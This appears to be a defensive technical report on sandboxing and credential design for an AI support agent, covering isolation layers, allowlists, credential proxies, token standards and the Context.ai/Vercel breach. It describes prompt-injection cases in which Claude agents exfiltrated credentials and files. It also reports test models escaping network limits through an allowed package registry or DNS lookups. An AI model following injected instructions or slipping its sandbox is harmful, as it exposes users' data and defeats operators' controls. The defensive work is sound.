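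*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent will take over its own VM. The program that enforces the rules therefore runs in a second VM, and hardware protection isolates the VMs from each other and from the host. The agent can reach files and the network only through the second VM, so the rules still apply after the agent has taken over the first. In a prototype, file access and short messages slowed by less than 15 percent, and network bandwidth fell by half or more. The design depends on modified firmware, so a support desk cannot simply install it. But any firm can adopt the principle of enforcing the rules from somewhere the agent's code does not run.

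### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic sells three agent products and isolates each one differently. Its rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent.

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. Users have no commands to approve, and a hijacked agent cannot damage their computers, but the agent also cannot work on files stored there. The sandbox is mainly there to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep tenants apart.

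Claude Code has to work on a developer's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but asked permission before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because developers can usually judge a command, but users soon tired of the requests and became less attentive to them. The company then added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Inside it, the agent can read files and write to its workspace without asking, and has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84 percent, though that figure doesn't directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. The limits on writing and network access no longer depend on a tired user reading each request.

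According to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands, the text commands that an agent uses to run programs. The agent's built-in file and web tools run outside it, as do local connectors and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. A rule that stops shell commands from reading a folder therefore does not stop the file-reading tool from reading it. Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document such details well enough for anyone to judge how far to trust the sandbox.

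Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to assess shell commands. Its first version ran in a full VM that could access only the workspace folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Credentials stayed in the host's protected store, and nothing outside the VM could grant the agent an exception. A hijacked agent could still ruin the workspace, but it could not reach the rest of the machine unless the user added connectors.

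Isolating Cowork in a VM caused a problem that Anthropic had not foreseen. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of attack. This software registered the VM as a single process and could not monitor what the agent was doing inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company that puts an agent in a VM has to plan how its security team will monitor the agent's activity.

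### Which files the agent can see

A mount makes a folder on the host visible inside the sandbox. If the team mounts only one customer's folder, the agent's code can't open the other 499 because they don't exist inside the sandbox. This is safer than mounting everything and listing the forbidden folders, since whoever writes the list may forget one.

Each Cowork mount also has one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. Read-only suits the support agent's work with contracts and invoices, which it needs to quote but not change. The no-delete mode suits an agent that files documents, but it does not fully protect them, because an agent that can write to a contract may still be able to replace its text.

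Path checks often fail to account for symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Opening a link opens whatever is at that location. Suppose customer 12's folder contains a link called "invoices" that points to customer 13's folder. A check of the written path alone would allow access, because that path is inside customer 12's folder. Anthropic therefore advises resolving every link to its real location before checking the path.

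Where the check runs also matters. Pirch and colleagues found that all four personal agents they studied enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. An attacker who subverts that code can then interfere with the checks meant to contain it. With mounts, the operating system or the VM enforces the limit, and the agent's code cannot change it.

A team can also give the agent copies of files and decide later which changes to keep. Sandlock can capture an agent's writes in a separate layer, which the operator then merges into the real files or discards. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a micro-VM system for coding agents that copies in a project without its credential files. The agent's changes come back as a patch, a list of differences, and a program outside the VM accepts or rejects the changes to each file before the originals are modified.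 If it rejects an unwanted deletion, the original file remains intact. However, someone has to write the rules for accepting changes or review the changes themselves.

Some files need protection because editing them can change how the agent behaves. Settings files may list commands to run or connectors to start, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, therefore considers it mandatory to block the agent from writing outside its workspace and from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are stored and even if the user approves the change.

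Reading a settings file too early can be just as dangerous. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had consented. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project, and Claude Code read the project's settings as it started up. Those settings could contain commands, which ran before the developer was asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user had accepted the folder before reading or running anything from it. Similarly, nothing in a customer's folder should be able to configure the support agent's harness.

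In the phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. No boundary stopped the agent from reading the credentials file or sending data to an outside address. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the file out of reach and blocking the upload regardless of intent.

Claude Code's sandbox, once the user turns it on, provides only half of this protection by default. It blocks direct network connections, and its list of permitted domains starts empty. But Claude Code Docs also state that sandboxed commands can read most of the machine's files, including the usual credential files, unless the user adds rules against it. If the user later allows a domain that accepts uploads, a sandboxed command could send those credentials there.

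### Where the agent can connect

Network control usually starts from default-deny, which blocks every connection that no rule permits. An allowlist then names the permitted destinations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The design blocks incoming and outgoing traffic by default, but lets the agent look up host names, contact an internal gateway and reach a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. The list must use host names because outside services often change their IP addresses. A sandbox that runs code usually gets no outside access.

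Incoming connections need rules as well. *Sandman* describes a live check in which an unrelated program on the same system ran commands inside sandboxes that had restricted outgoing traffic. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox. In another check, all six sandboxes labelled to deny outside access could still reach the internet, because the component that should have installed the block was missing from their set-up. A label or setting is therefore poor evidence that a block exists. The test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under restrictions, tries the forbidden connections before each agent starts and replaces the sandbox if a restriction fails.

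A program can leak data just by looking up a domain's address. The request may travel to a server that the domain's owner controls, and the domain name itself can carry information. Ghosh cites a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted servers.

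Ghosh's own design goes further by giving the VM no network card. The agent can only pass requests to a program on the host, and that program looks up the hostnames itself. It always refuses private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist, including the address where a cloud server can get its own credentials. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale for rating such controls. Limits that the sandboxed program could ignore rate lowest, kernel-enforced limits rate higher, and structural limits rate highest. A VM with no network card seems to belong at the top.

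An allowlist of addresses is also too coarse for many purposes. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's service may share an address with a legitimate one. A proxy, a program that all the traffic passes through, can apply narrower rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an agent-training system with a proxy that checks each request's host, path and method (whether it reads or sends data) and denies any request that no rule allows. An audit mode records what a policy would block without blocking it, so a team can find out what the agent needs before enforcing the rules.

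A proxy has to decrypt encrypted connections to check the paths and methods of requests. The software in the sandbox must then accept a certificate from the proxy, which adds work. The proxy can also read everything the agent sends.

Even a well-known host can be the wrong one to allow for a particular task. Coding agents often need registries, the public stores of software packages. The *Avalon-M1* team found that registries could also contain the fix an agent was supposed to work out for itself, so they recommend basing each policy on the task as well as the host. Allowlists for coding agents can still get long. *Permission Denied* used one with 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code's web version.

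Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because Cowork cannot work without contacting them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this entry to steal files. A file in the user's workspace carried hidden instructions and the attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

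The sandbox had enforced its rules correctly, but the rules permitted more than Anthropic had realised. The company now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the agent every function behind it. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the VM that passes requests to its service only if they carry the VM's own session token. The proxy is inside the VM because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Code that took full control of the VM might be able to tamper with the proxy. Abdollahi and colleagues moved enforcement to a second VM to avoid this problem.

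An approved service may also have flaws that an agent can exploit. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had reached the internet through the only network service their environment allowed, an internal store of software packages. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an agent that takes over an allowlisted destination can reach whatever that destination can. These were highly capable models working on a hacking test with some of their safeguards removed, so the case does not predict what a support agent would do. But it means every service on an allowlist is part of the boundary, so the team has to keep each one patched and restrict what it can connect to.

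### Isolating the tool or the whole agent

The team also has to decide how much of the agent to put inside the sandbox. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) compares two arrangements that Browser Use, a company that runs web agents, has tried. The first isolates only the tool, so the harness stays on the company's server and sends code to a sandbox to run. The second isolates the whole agent. The harness runs in the sandbox without service credentials and sends every outside request to a control plane, a separate service that holds the credentials and carries out the requests.

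Isolating only the tool is simpler, but it leaves the harness exposed. The harness reads whatever strangers send, and a flaw in how it opens an attachment could let an attacker run code on the server that holds its credentials. Any tool that runs outside the sandbox, such as a connector on the same server, has the same problem.

If the team isolates the whole agent, an attacker who takes over the harness finds little to steal. Browser Use, which now works this way, can also stop or replace an agent without touching the rest of its system. Each operation needs an extra trip across the network, though Cundric calls the delay negligible compared with the time a model takes. The company also now has to run three services instead of one. A hijacked agent can still request anything its session permits from the control plane, so the control plane needs to check each request as a harness would.

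The control plane is also likely to be custom software, and Anthropic has found that isolation tends to fail in custom components. Across its three products, the established sandbox technologies held up, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself let files out. A firm that builds a control plane should therefore expect to devote much of its security testing to it.

Cowork moved in the opposite direction from Browser Use. The whole agent originally ran inside the VM, so if the VM failed to start, the product was useless. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, so the agent can now respond when the VM fails and help the user fix it. The company also moved local connectors out, partly because some had to work with other programs on the host.

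Anthropic says that moving the harness has minimal effect on security, because the VM still limits which files and addresses the agent's code can reach. That is true of the code, but local connectors now run with the same access as other software on the user's computer, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow. The two companies probably differ because their products run in different settings. Browser Use runs millions of agents on shared servers, where a runaway agent can disrupt everyone else's work. Anthropic's Cowork runs on one person's desktop, where it matters more that the agent still responds when something breaks.

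### A stack for the support agent

Under Anthropic's rule, the support agent needs strict limits that do not depend on supervision, because the staff are not programmers and nobody will check each command when there are 200 emails a day. The agent also runs on the firm's servers and handles data from 500 tenants, so it has both Cowork's lack of supervision and claude.ai's need to keep customers apart.

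The cheapest way to isolate code is to have none. If the agent only ever needs to add up invoices, a programmer can write a fixed function for that and remove the tool that runs arbitrary scripts. Suppose, however, that customers send spreadsheets in so many formats that the firm decides to keep it. The following stack would suit it:

| Layer | Setting |
|---|---|
| Code | A new gVisor sandbox for each email, on a server used for nothing else |
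| Files | Read-only copies of the verified customer's files, and one temporary folder for writing |
| Network for the code | None |
| Network for the harness | The model provider and the mail, file and payment services |
| Harness | In its own container, separate from the code sandbox |

Start-up time is no reason to choose a weaker sandbox here. By Wang and Zheng's figures, bubblewrap starts about 170 milliseconds faster than gVisor, which would save 34 seconds over a day's 200 emails. Even if each sandbox took the 3.7 seconds that *Sandman* reports, the total wait would be about 12 minutes, spread over the day.

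The choice between gVisor and a micro-VM is closer. A micro-VM has the stronger boundary, and the invented firm should use one if its cloud provider offers them ready-made. But the firm rents ordinary cloud servers, which may not support micro-VMs, while gVisor runs on them without special hardware. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* describes how to combine gVisor with an existing Kubernetes project for running agents, so the firm need not build its own sandbox manager. Because the rented server is itself a VM, an attacker would have to break gVisor and then the server's kernel, and would find no mail token, refund key or stored mail there. Other customers' files would be at risk only if the agent was processing them on that server at the time.

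Each email needs a fresh sandbox that is deleted once the email has been handled. gVisor's documentation advises running different customers' work in separate sandboxes, because code that goes wrong can still reach everything its sandbox has access to. Agache and colleagues describe a similar rule in the early design of Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' code, where functions could share a VM only if they belonged to the same customer. A fresh sandbox for each email also prevents a script from leaving something behind for the next customer.

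The file service should copy in only the files the task needs, after resolving any links, and the harness should discard the temporary folder at the end. Only the script's result, such as a total, comes out. The harness has to treat that result as untrusted text, since a hostile spreadsheet may have influenced it. Wang and Zheng likewise note that chaining sandboxes can limit what each stage can do, but that a compromised stage can still affect what it passes to the next.

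The firm can isolate the harness's code tool and leave out a full control plane, because it has one agent with a fixed set of tools and a control plane would be more custom software to defend. This arrangement is weakest where the harness handles strangers' files, so the harness should open every attachment inside the code sandbox and receive only the extracted text. If the firm later lets staff install third-party plugins in the harness, it should move the whole agent into a sandbox.

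The harness's four permitted destinations need narrow rules as well. Given the Cowork incident, the harness should be able to reach the model provider only with the firm's own key, and only for the functions that the agent uses. A proxy outside the harness can enforce this and could also attach the credentials to each request.

With this stack in place, a script can no longer pick up saved credentials, because its sandbox contains none. It also cannot send a customer's files to an outside server. But most of the other threats to the support agent do not involve code. A plausible complaint can still lead the agent to issue a refund the firm does not owe, and a dropped instruction can still lead it to delete mail. The refund and deletion requests reach the payment and mail services through connections the firm has deliberately opened.

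No sandbox is designed to stop an agent from misusing services it is authorised to use. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude such misuse from Airlock's guarantees, and Ghosh writes that Tracekit Box controls which services the agent may contact but not what it sends them. The network layer cannot distinguish a $60 refund for a real double charge from one for an invented double charge, because both are the same permitted request to the same payment service.

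## Choosing how credentials reach the services the agent uses

The payment service pays any refund request that arrives with a valid credential, and the file service opens any folder the credential covers, so the team has to limit the credentials themselves. It must decide whose identity the agent acts under, who holds each credential, how long it lasts and what it permits. Getting one of these right does not settle the others. For instance, the firm could lock its file key in a vault no attacker can open and still let the agent use that key to read all 20,000 customer files.

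### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it an employee's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable. If the agent pays a bad refund under an employee's name, the log will not show whether the agent or the employee paid it. The agent can also access everything the employee can.

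The alternative is to give the agent its own account. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that an agent doing a job for the business should act under its own identity, with permissions that fit the job. An agent doing a task for one person also needs its own identity, but each of its requests should carry that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person have permission to do, and the logs record both identities.

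The support agent answers every customer and works for the business rather than for any one member of staff, so the firm should give it its own account. The firm should also narrow the agent's access by tying each session to one verified customer, because a reply should contain only what that customer may see. Tying the session to a staff member would not narrow access, since staff can open every folder.

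### Keys that the agent can read

A key is most exposed in the prompt. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where copies can end up: the conversation history, logs, memory stores, code the model writes and error messages. Many of these are meant to keep text and make it retrievable, so deleting the original message does not remove the copies.

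Developers more often put keys in environment variables, named settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls this arguably the simplest method and the least secure. Any code running in the same environment can print the key with one short command. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted agent service that kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

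In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills leak credentials. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. The researchers took a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results. The reviewers confirmed 1,708 problems in 520 skills, or 3.1 percent of the sample. Of those skills, 83 were malicious and 437 had ordinary programming flaws.

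Debugging output caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the flawed skills. Programmers often print a program's settings while debugging, which does little harm if only they see the output. But agent software feeds printed output back into the model's context, where a later question or an injected instruction can retrieve it. Sandbox tests confirmed that an attacker could exploit the leaks in 466 of the 520 affected skills, and nearly all of those leaks occurred in routine use.

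The study counted published skills, not installations, so it can't show how many working agents have leaked a key. It does give the support firm a reason to check whether the harness prints its settings or outgoing requests anywhere the model can read, because a key printed there could end up in a reply to a customer.

An attacker who obtains such a key can do everything it permits, from any computer, until staff revoke it. A key that expires sooner reduces the damage, unless a longer-lived credential is stored with it. Many services issue a refresh token with the access token, so that a program can get new access tokens without asking the user again. Thakker calls a refresh token in the agent's environment "a long-lived secret by another name".

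Some platforms instead give the agent an identity token, which proves which agent it is but grants no access by itself. The agent exchanges it for a very short-lived access token. According to Cloudflare, many services do not support this exchange, so the platform has to build it. A hijacked agent can still make the exchange and use the access token.

### A token built into one resource

A team can also attach the credential to a resource while setting up the sandbox, before the model has read anything. Anthropic does this with Git, which tracks versions of code. The set-up program uses a repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox, then adds the token to the copy's connection to the original repository. The agent can then fetch and submit changes without handling the token.

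A hijacked agent can still read that repository and submit bad code to it, but the token doesn't give it access to any others. Teams that copy the pattern need to check where the token is stored, because if they write it into the repository's web address, Git saves it as plain text in the project's settings, where the agent's code can read it.

The support agent's equivalent is a read-only mount of one customer's folder, which the host connects to the file store with its own credential.

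### One file request through a credential proxy

With a credential proxy, the agent never holds the real credential. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the credential to each approved outgoing request, usually in a header, which is a labelled line at the top of a web request.

Suppose customer 12 writes to ask how much notice her contract requires.

1. An intake program, which uses no language model, verifies that the email comes from customer 12. It opens a session that permits reading her files for 15 minutes, and gives the harness a random session token.
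2. The model reads the email and produces a tool call that asks for "contract.pdf". The call has no field for a customer number, so the model cannot choose whose contract to open.
3. The harness turns the call into a request to the file service, with the session token in the header where the real credential would normally go. The firewall leaves the proxy as the only way out.
4. The harness starts an encrypted connection, and the proxy answers in the file service's place. It presents a certificate from the firm's own certificate authority, which the team has told the harness to trust. The proxy can now decrypt the request.
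5. The proxy looks up the session token. It finds customer 12, checks that the session is still open, and checks that the request only reads a file. If any check fails, it refuses the request.
6. The proxy directs the request to customer 12's folder, gets the real credential from a vault and writes it over the session token.
7. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, this time to the real file service, and checks that service's certificate before sending anything.
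8. The file service returns the contract. The proxy logs the session and the file name, and passes the contract back over the first connection. The harness adds the text to the context, and the model can answer the question.

Step 4 is necessary when the agent runs software that always contacts a service at its usual address, but it fails with programs that accept only the service's own certificate. Cundric, in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a simpler method for calls to model providers. Browser Use configures the agent's software to send those calls to the control plane's own address, so the control plane doesn't have to impersonate the provider. The support firm can do the same because it writes its own harness.

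The proxy also has to check the destination before it adds a credential. Otherwise a hijacked agent could send a request to the attacker's server, and the proxy would attach the key. Docker's *Manage credentials*, the documentation for a sandbox product, describes a proxy that adds each credential only to requests for listed domains. The sandbox contains a placeholder such as "proxy-managed" instead of the key. The proxy also leaves credentials out of unencrypted requests, which anyone along the route could read.

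The real key can still come back in a response, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For user-defined keys, Docker's proxy searches responses and masks the key, including several encoded forms of it. Docker warns in its documentation that this can miss some keys, for example when a service splits a key across separate fields.

The session token is a credential too, although a weak one. An attacker who steals it can use it only by reaching the proxy before the session expires, so the firm should make the proxy reachable only from the agent's own network. Cloudflare's design needs no token. Its proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox and identifies each sandbox by its container number, so it can use a different key for each one. Cloudflare sells this product and its comparison favours it, but an attacker does have less to steal from a sandbox that holds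 no session token.

A hijacked agent can still send any request the proxy would approve. In the example, it can read all 40 of customer 12's files, including those unrelated to her question.

### Tool servers and vaults

A proxy for web requests has to filter them by address and method, which is difficult for some services. A tool server instead offers the agent a short list of named operations, such as "read file", and builds the requests itself. Anthropic connects its hosted agents to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services. Claude calls a tool through a dedicated proxy, which receives a token for the session. The proxy then fetches the matching OAuth token from a vault and calls the outside service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has the OAuth token.

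Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, uses a similar design for most of the services its internal agent needs. The agent submits a session token, the name of a service, a method and the details. The server looks up what the session may do, then either makes the call with the real credential or refuses it. Browserbase adds keys at the network level only for model providers and code hosting.

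The list of operations has to be short to be useful. In Browserbase's published example, an agent that finds and records feature requests in closed support tickets may call every method of the customer database and the support system. A hostile ticket could therefore lead the agent to try methods of those two services that its job doesn't require, although it could not reach the rest of the company's systems.

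Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, which makes the vault they tested in September 2026. They ran two experiments in Corvic's sandbox, each with access to one outside service, and wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand. All 16 probes, in seven categories, gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no credential. The researchers found no key in the environment variables or in 12 places where credentials are often stored. They also sent requests to three services that echo whatever they receive, and the GitHub credential did not appear in the replies.

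In the other experiment, the call that should have succeeded failed because the vault was set up to send the key in a header, while the service, a source of economic data, expected it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues take this as a reminder that storing a key centrally does not ensure that the connection is set up correctly. The failure also weakens their evidence, because the experiment never showed that the vault was supplying a working key. Only the GitHub experiment shows the vault both adding the key where it should and leaving it out elsewhere.

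The tests did not cover redirects, stolen refresh tokens, prompt injection or an attacker who controls the approved service. The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on five-point scales. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the vendor's opinions, but the second is more credible because it is unfavourable to the vendor's own product and a vault does not change what a token permits.

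Thakker describes several mistakes in such designs. Putting a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. A proxy that passes the caller's token to the next service creates another place to steal it, and a single shared credential makes every agent look the same in the service's logs. A proxy also concentrates authority. The support firm's proxy would hold the credentials for mail, files, payments and the model provider, so it should run on a separate machine and never open a customer's attachment.

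### Presigned file links

The proxy can issue presigned links so that large files bypass it. A presigned link is a web address that contains a signature, and anyone who has the link can read or upload a particular file until it expires.

Cundric describes how Browser Use moves files in and out of its sandboxes this way. The sandbox requests a link from the control plane, which uses its own storage credentials to create one for that session. The sandbox then transfers the file through the link over an ordinary encrypted connection.

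A hijacked agent can forward the link to someone outside, who can then fetch the file without an account. The firm should therefore create a link only when the harness needs the file, and set it to expire within a few minutes. The link should stay out of the model's context, since the model needs only the contract's text.

Upload links can also get around an egress allowlist. An attacker can create an upload link for their own storage account and put it in an email. If the allowlist includes that storage provider, the agent can send files there without a credential of its own, much as the attacker's key let Claude Cowork upload files through an approved address. The support agent's code sandbox has no network connection, so this attack would have to go through the harness.

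### Token exchange and tokens tied to a key

The designs so far may not show the receiving service who asked for the work. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within a single task and hand parts of it to other agents. RFC 8693, an OAuth standard for token exchange, provides a way to record this.

The agent's software sends two tokens to the server that issues credentials. The subject token represents the person the agent is acting for, and the actor token represents the agent. The server checks both and returns a new token that identifies the person and, in a separate field, the agent. The receiving service can base its decision on both identities and log them. If the new token leaves out the agent, the service cannot distinguish the agent from the person, which the standard calls impersonation.

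The issuing server's policy decides what the token permits, even when the token names both the person and the agent, and a careless policy could give the agent all of the person's access. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to reduce the authority each time one agent hands work to another. A hijacked agent can still do whatever the token allows, but investigators can see that the agent did it and for whom.

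The support desk cannot use the standard in its usual form, because a customer who emails has not logged in and has no token to exchange. The intake program's session token does a similar job by naming the agent and the customer. If the firm moved support to a web page where customers log in, it could use the standard token exchange.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A team can instead tie a token to a cryptographic key. NIST recommends one way to do this, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), as a defence against many kinds of token theft. The program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the issuing server links the token to the public key. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement that names the request's address and method. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce this signature.

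If the private key sits in the same folder as the token, the thief can take both. A signing service that holds the key outside the sandbox prevents this. Docker's sandboxes can forward requests to such a service for SSH, a standard for secure remote connections. Programs in the sandbox can request a signature but can't read or copy the key. A hijacked agent can still request signatures for as long as it runs.

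### The confused deputy

All of these designs make a credential harder to steal or easier to trace, but the agent can still misuse it. Norm Hardy described the general problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. That folder also held the company's billing records. A user who had no access to the billing file named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority on behalf of a user who lacked that authority.

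The support agent is in the same position when a customer emails to ask for another customer's contract. If the agent's credential covers every folder, the file service grants access because the agent may open the contract, without checking whether the customer may.

A credential proxy can be a second confused deputy. Thakker says that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request the agent makes is a confused deputy "waiting for instructions". The secret is safe, but the attacker doesn't need it because the proxy will use it on request. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a warning from the six national cyber agencies that such actions, carried out under a trusted identity, produce logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection".

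Deciding each request by the authority of the person the agent is serving prevents this. For the support agent, the intake program records the customer's identity in the session before the model reads the email, and the proxy takes the identity from there. A request for customer 13's contract in another customer's session then fails, however persuasive the email was, because nothing in the email can change the session.

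This does not prevent wrong actions that both the customer and the agent are authorised to take, such as a refund to the customer's own account for a double charge she invented. To stop that, the proxy would need to check her claim against the billing records, which is a rule about refunds, not credentials.

### 20,000 files or 40

The table compares four designs for the support agent's file access, supposing that an injected email has hijacked one session.

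| Design | Files the session can read | Credential the attacker can steal |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key in the harness's environment | 20,000 | The key, which works anywhere until staff revoke it |
| The same key behind a proxy that does not check the customer | 20,000 | None that works outside |
| A 15-minute token for one customer, held by the harness | 40 | A token for those 40 files, which works anywhere until it expires |
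| A session token for one customer, accepted only by the proxy | 40 | None that works outside |

Moving the shared key behind a proxy does not protect the other 499 customers if the proxy approves every file request. Limiting the credential to one customer cuts the number of customers exposed from 500 to one, even if the harness holds the token. If the firm has time for only one of these changes, it should limit the credential.

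The figure of 40 assumes the attacker controls only what the model does in one session. If a malicious attachment took over the harness program itself, the attacker could wait and use each new session token as it arrived. With 200 emails a day, all from different customers, that would expose up to 8,000 files a day. Restarting the harness in a fresh container for each email brings the limit back to 40, provided the old container cannot alter the new one.

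The last design also depends on the proxy's code being correct if the credential behind it still opens every folder. The model might request "../13/contract.pdf", which on many systems points to a neighbouring folder. If the proxy adds customer 12's folder to the front of that name without checking where the result leads, it will fetch customer 13's contract. The firm can guard against this by having the file service issue credentials that each open only one folder, so that the proxy and the file service would both have to make the same mistake.

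The same applies to mail. A token that can read the whole mailbox exposes all stored mail, so the intake program should fetch the new message and its thread and pass only those to the harness.

### The Context.ai and Vercel breach

A firm that runs its own proxy at least knows where its tokens are. In 2026 an attacker got into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, using a token that an outside AI vendor had stored. The attack did not involve prompt injection or a misbehaving agent.

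The vendor, Context.ai, released a workspace in June 2025 in which AI agents helped people write documents and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications, using OAuth tokens that Context.ai held. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and chose "Allow All" for permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google settings appear to have let the employee grant this access without anyone else's approval.

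The break-in probably began on a Context.ai employee's computer. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) cites the security company Hudson Rock's finding that the Lumma Stealer malware infected the computer in February 2026. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of such infections. The malware collected work passwords and keys.

In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, warned one customer and shut down the affected systems. It learned only in April, from Vercel and its own further investigation, that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens.

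By then the attacker had used one of the tokens to take over the employee's Google account, and from there the employee's Vercel account. Vercel (2026) says the attacker then moved into its internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which store application settings, including passwords and keys for other services. The attacker could decrypt any variable that the customer had not marked as "sensitive". Marking a variable this way prevented anyone from reading it back, and Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any of the marked variables.

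Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and told affected customers to replace their keys. It later found a few more accounts the attacker had compromised. It also checked the software packages it publishes, which many other companies build into their products, and found no tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October.

Some claims about the breach remain uncertain. Someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the data for $2 million, but an analyst at Google thought this was probably an impostor. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, and that the key had existed only at Vercel. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) treats this as a single unconfirmed report. Trend Micro also corrected its first version, which had wrongly dated the initial break-in to June 2024 and overstated how many customers'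 secrets were exposed.

The token was valuable because of choices that Context.ai, Vercel and the employee had made. It gave broad access under the employee's identity, and a vendor stored it alongside other people's tokens. Trend Micro notes that OAuth access of this kind needs no password, survives a password change and is rarely reviewed after the first approval. Tying the token to a key might have stopped the attacker from using it elsewhere, but an attacker with access to Context.ai's systems might have found the key too.

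Vercel has since made new variables sensitive by default. According to The Hacker News, Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security compared the breach with earlier ones at other software vendors and said none of it had "required a novel AI attack technique". Blasco thinks AI agents make the problem worse because their vendors are often young companies that hold broad tokens for many customers.

The support firm's threat table left out the threat this breach illustrates, a compromised supplier. If the firm bought a hosted support agent, the vendor would probably store its mail, file and payment tokens. A thief could use them to call those services directly, bypassing the firm's sandbox, proxy and harness. Only the limits those services enforce would still apply. The firm should ask the vendor to use tokens with the narrowest scope that works, and find out how to revoke them without the vendor's help.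 Its Google or Microsoft administrator should also stop staff from connecting new applications to their work accounts without approval.

### NIST's work on agent identity

There is no finished official guide to these choices yet. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, leads the US government's main effort. It began this work in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It received more than 600 responses.

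In August, *Back to the Future* used those comments to argue that companies were repeating old mistakes, such as shared logins and permanent keys. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that the NCCoE also outlined plans that month to demonstrate how to identify agents and control their access in a software development setting.

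*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October, gives the most specific guidance so far. It sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, which staff can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Preventing a confused deputy requires several of the principles together, including delegation and least privilege.

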